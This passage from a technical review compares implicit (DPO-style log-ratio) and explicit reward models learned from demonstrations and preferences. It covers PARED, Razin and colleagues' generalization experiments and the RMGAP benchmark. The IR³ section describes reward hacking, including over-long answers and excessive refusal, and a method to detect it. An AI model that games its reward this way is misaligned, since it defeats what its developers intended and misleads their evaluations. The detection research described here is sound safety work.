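The theory in *Beyond Imitation* justifies the uncorrected reward, which failed. The halfway checkpoint's log probability generally isn't a shaping term, so subtracting it can change which policy is best. The corrected reward favours whatever became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning, and training on it pushes the model further in that direction. The correction seems to be a useful heuristic, but that isn't evidence that the fine-tuned model contained the expert's reward.

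### An explicit reward from demonstrations

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, a method that trains a separate reward on eight features of a response: its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter language model. PARED fits a logistic classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the responses of the model being trained, and uses the logarithm of the classifier's output as the reward. It refits the classifier as the model changes. The classifier's coefficients show which features raise the reward.

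GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The table shows how often another language model preferred each method's responses to those of the original 3-billion-parameter model, excluding ties.

| Method | From the original model | After fine-tuning on the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | – | 79.0% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
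| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

DPO is an implicit method for preference data. Here it too learned from demonstrations, by treating each one as better than a response from the model. The comparison with PARED is close to a direct one between implicit and explicit rewards, but only PARED had the larger model's scores. After fine-tuning, the 95% intervals for DPO and PARED overlap slightly.

Those scores alone can't explain PARED's result after fine-tuning, because maximising them directly made the fine-tuned model worse. Learning how the features differ between demonstrations and current responses helped when training started from the fine-tuned model, but made no difference when it started from the original model.

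A classifier of this kind can still be mediocre at ranking the model's own responses. In a separate test, it ranked a demonstration above a model response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. When Wiliński and colleagues used it to pick the best of 16 responses from one model, the response it picked beat a random alternative only 58% of the time. They suspect that the 16 responses were too similar for the choice to matter much.

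### Preference comparisons and the log-ratio reward

Preference data consist of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The usual model of how people choose is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\Pr(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

An explicit method trains a reward network to make the recorded choices likely, then trains a policy on the network's rewards. In 2023, two papers removed the reward network. One of them, Hejna and Sadigh's *Inverse Preference Learning*, was designed for control tasks. It replaces each reward in the Bradley–Terry model with $Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, as IQ-Learn does for demonstrations, so that the preferences train the Q-function directly. It performed comparably to methods with separate reward networks while training fewer parameters.

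*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, does the same for language models. Developers usually want a tuned model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Define $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

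$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. DPO therefore uses the log-ratio in place of the reward and trains the language model directly to make the recorded choices likely. If tuning makes one response three times as likely as before and another half as likely, then at $\beta = 0.1$ their rewards differ by $0.1 \log 6 \approx 0.18$, which corresponds to a 54% chance that a person prefers the first.

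### A matched comparison

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, using the same starting models, preference data and loss for both. The explicit reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden representation that the network produces after reading the whole response. The implicit reward uses the log-ratio. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, three times each. The table shows how often each kind of reward picked the better response.

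| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | new chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | new maths examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | a different maths benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward models did better than the implicit ones when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When models trained on chat were tested on maths and code, the implicit ones scored ten points higher. Razin and colleagues explain the first result but leave the second as an open question.

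They find the cause in how each kind of reward changes during training. If the hidden representations $h$ stay fixed, a training step on one pair changes the explicit reward of another response $\bar y$ in proportion to

$$\big\langle h_{x,\bar y},\ h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle.$$

The reward of $\bar y$ rises if its representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. These representations largely capture meaning, so the reward of a paraphrase of a good response rises too.

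The change in an implicit reward also depends on whether the two responses use the same tokens. Token probabilities must sum to one, so making one token more likely can make its synonyms less likely. Training can therefore lower the reward of a response that means the same as the chosen one.

The effect is clearest for single-token responses. The difference between two such responses' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so with fixed representations, a training step changes only the output weights of those two tokens. Two tokens that never appeared in training keep their initial reward difference of zero, and the implicit model can do no better than chance at ranking them.

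In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models to prefer four responses expressing agreement with a statement over four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of model were perfect on those responses. On paraphrases of them, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were correct only 2% of the time. The implicit models had learned preferences about particular words, and these preferences reversed on synonyms.

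Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to generate them. It can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while making correct responses at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as before, so correct responses that were extremely rare at the start can remain rare. This contradicts a common alternative explanation, that an implicit model has a harder job because it must learn to do both.

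They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more than the explicit models' 98.0%, but never generated one. The gap in the main experiments remained when the explicit models used the representations of intermediate tokens, and when the implicit models were used without the reference model.

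### RMGAP: different readers, different preferences

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to what a user asks for. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and four prompts, each written so that a different response fits best. For example, one prompt might ask for a legal definition of armed robbery and another for an explanation for teenagers. The table shows three models with 8 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

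| Reward model | Type | Correct in pairs | Correct among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, endogenous reward | implicit, no added training | 61.3% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |

A model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses in the same order would get exactly 50% and 25%, so the DPO model adjusts its ranking only slightly to the prompt.

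The 14.6-point gap between the top and bottom rows isn't a fair comparison of the two types, because those models had different training data and base models. The two Tulu models, which share a base model, differ by 7.3 points. But Zhou and Li evaluated existing models instead of training matched ones, so *RMGAP* is weaker evidence about the cause than Razin and colleagues' experiments.

The endogenous reward also differs here from the theory. Zhou and Li discount each token's log probability by a factor of 0.93 per step into the response, so the first 50 tokens carry about 97% of the weight. Even in the domain with the shortest responses, the average length is more than 400 tokens, so the score mostly measures how well a response begins.

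### Reconstructing a reward to find reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model raises its reward without doing what its developers wanted, for example by writing longer answers because the reward model scores them higher. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for reward hacking by reconstructing an explicit reward from a tuned model's behaviour. The tuned model acts as the expert, so this is learning from demonstrations, even though the model was tuned using preferences.

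The method works in three steps:

1. For each prompt, collect one response from the tuned model and several from the model before tuning. Train a reward network to pick out the tuned model's response.
2. Break the network's last hidden layer into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each hidden representation using a few features from a large set. The reward is then approximately a sum of contributions from these features.
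3. Measure each feature's average contribution on known examples of hacking. Flag the feature if that contribution is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal.

The best possible reward network in step 1 computes the log-ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the original model's, up to a term that depends on the prompt. This explicit reward therefore has the same target as DPO's implicit one, but a separate network computes it from the text, so a user can examine and edit the network's features. The method needs only samples from the two models, not their probabilities.

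Beigi and colleagues tested the method in cases where they knew the reward used in tuning, including cases of excessive length and excessive refusal. The reconstructed reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the known reward. Models trained on the reconstructed reward were about as good as the original tuned models, winning 48% to 52% of their comparisons. The flagged features detected hacked responses with over 90% precision, and removing or penalising them reduced hacking while keeping the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level.

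Step 3 requires examples of the hacking it is meant to detect, so the method is better at explaining a known problem than at finding an unknown one. The reconstruction also covers only what tuning changed, so a bad behavior that the model already had before tuning would not appear in the log-ratio.

### What carries over to control tasks

Two of the main difficulties that implicit methods face in control don't arise in language. Each token has one known effect, so there is no error from sampling the next state. That effect also never changes, so a reward learned under old dynamics can't become wrong under new ones, as it did for the ant with two disabled legs. These language results therefore can't show whether an implicit reward would still work if the dynamics changed.

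The tests are also easier to pass than those for robots, because they mostly compare complete responses to the same prompt, where shaping cancels. A reward that does well on them may still be wrong about individual steps. IQ-Learn's 0.99 correlation on Hopper has the same limitation, since it was measured on episode totals.

Razin and colleagues' explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards probably doesn't apply to most robots. The explanation depends on the model having separate output weights for each of many thousands of tokens, some of which rarely or never appear in the preference data. A Q-network for continuous actions takes the action as an input, so similar actions share weights. Q-networks for video games have a separate output for each action, but there are so few actions that training usually covers them all.

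The broader result of the language experiments is more relevant to control. An implicit and an explicit model can fit the same data equally well and still differ on unfamiliar cases, in either direction. A similar test in control would train IQ-Learn and ML-IRL on the same demonstrations, with the same reward inputs, and compare their rewards in states the expert never visited.
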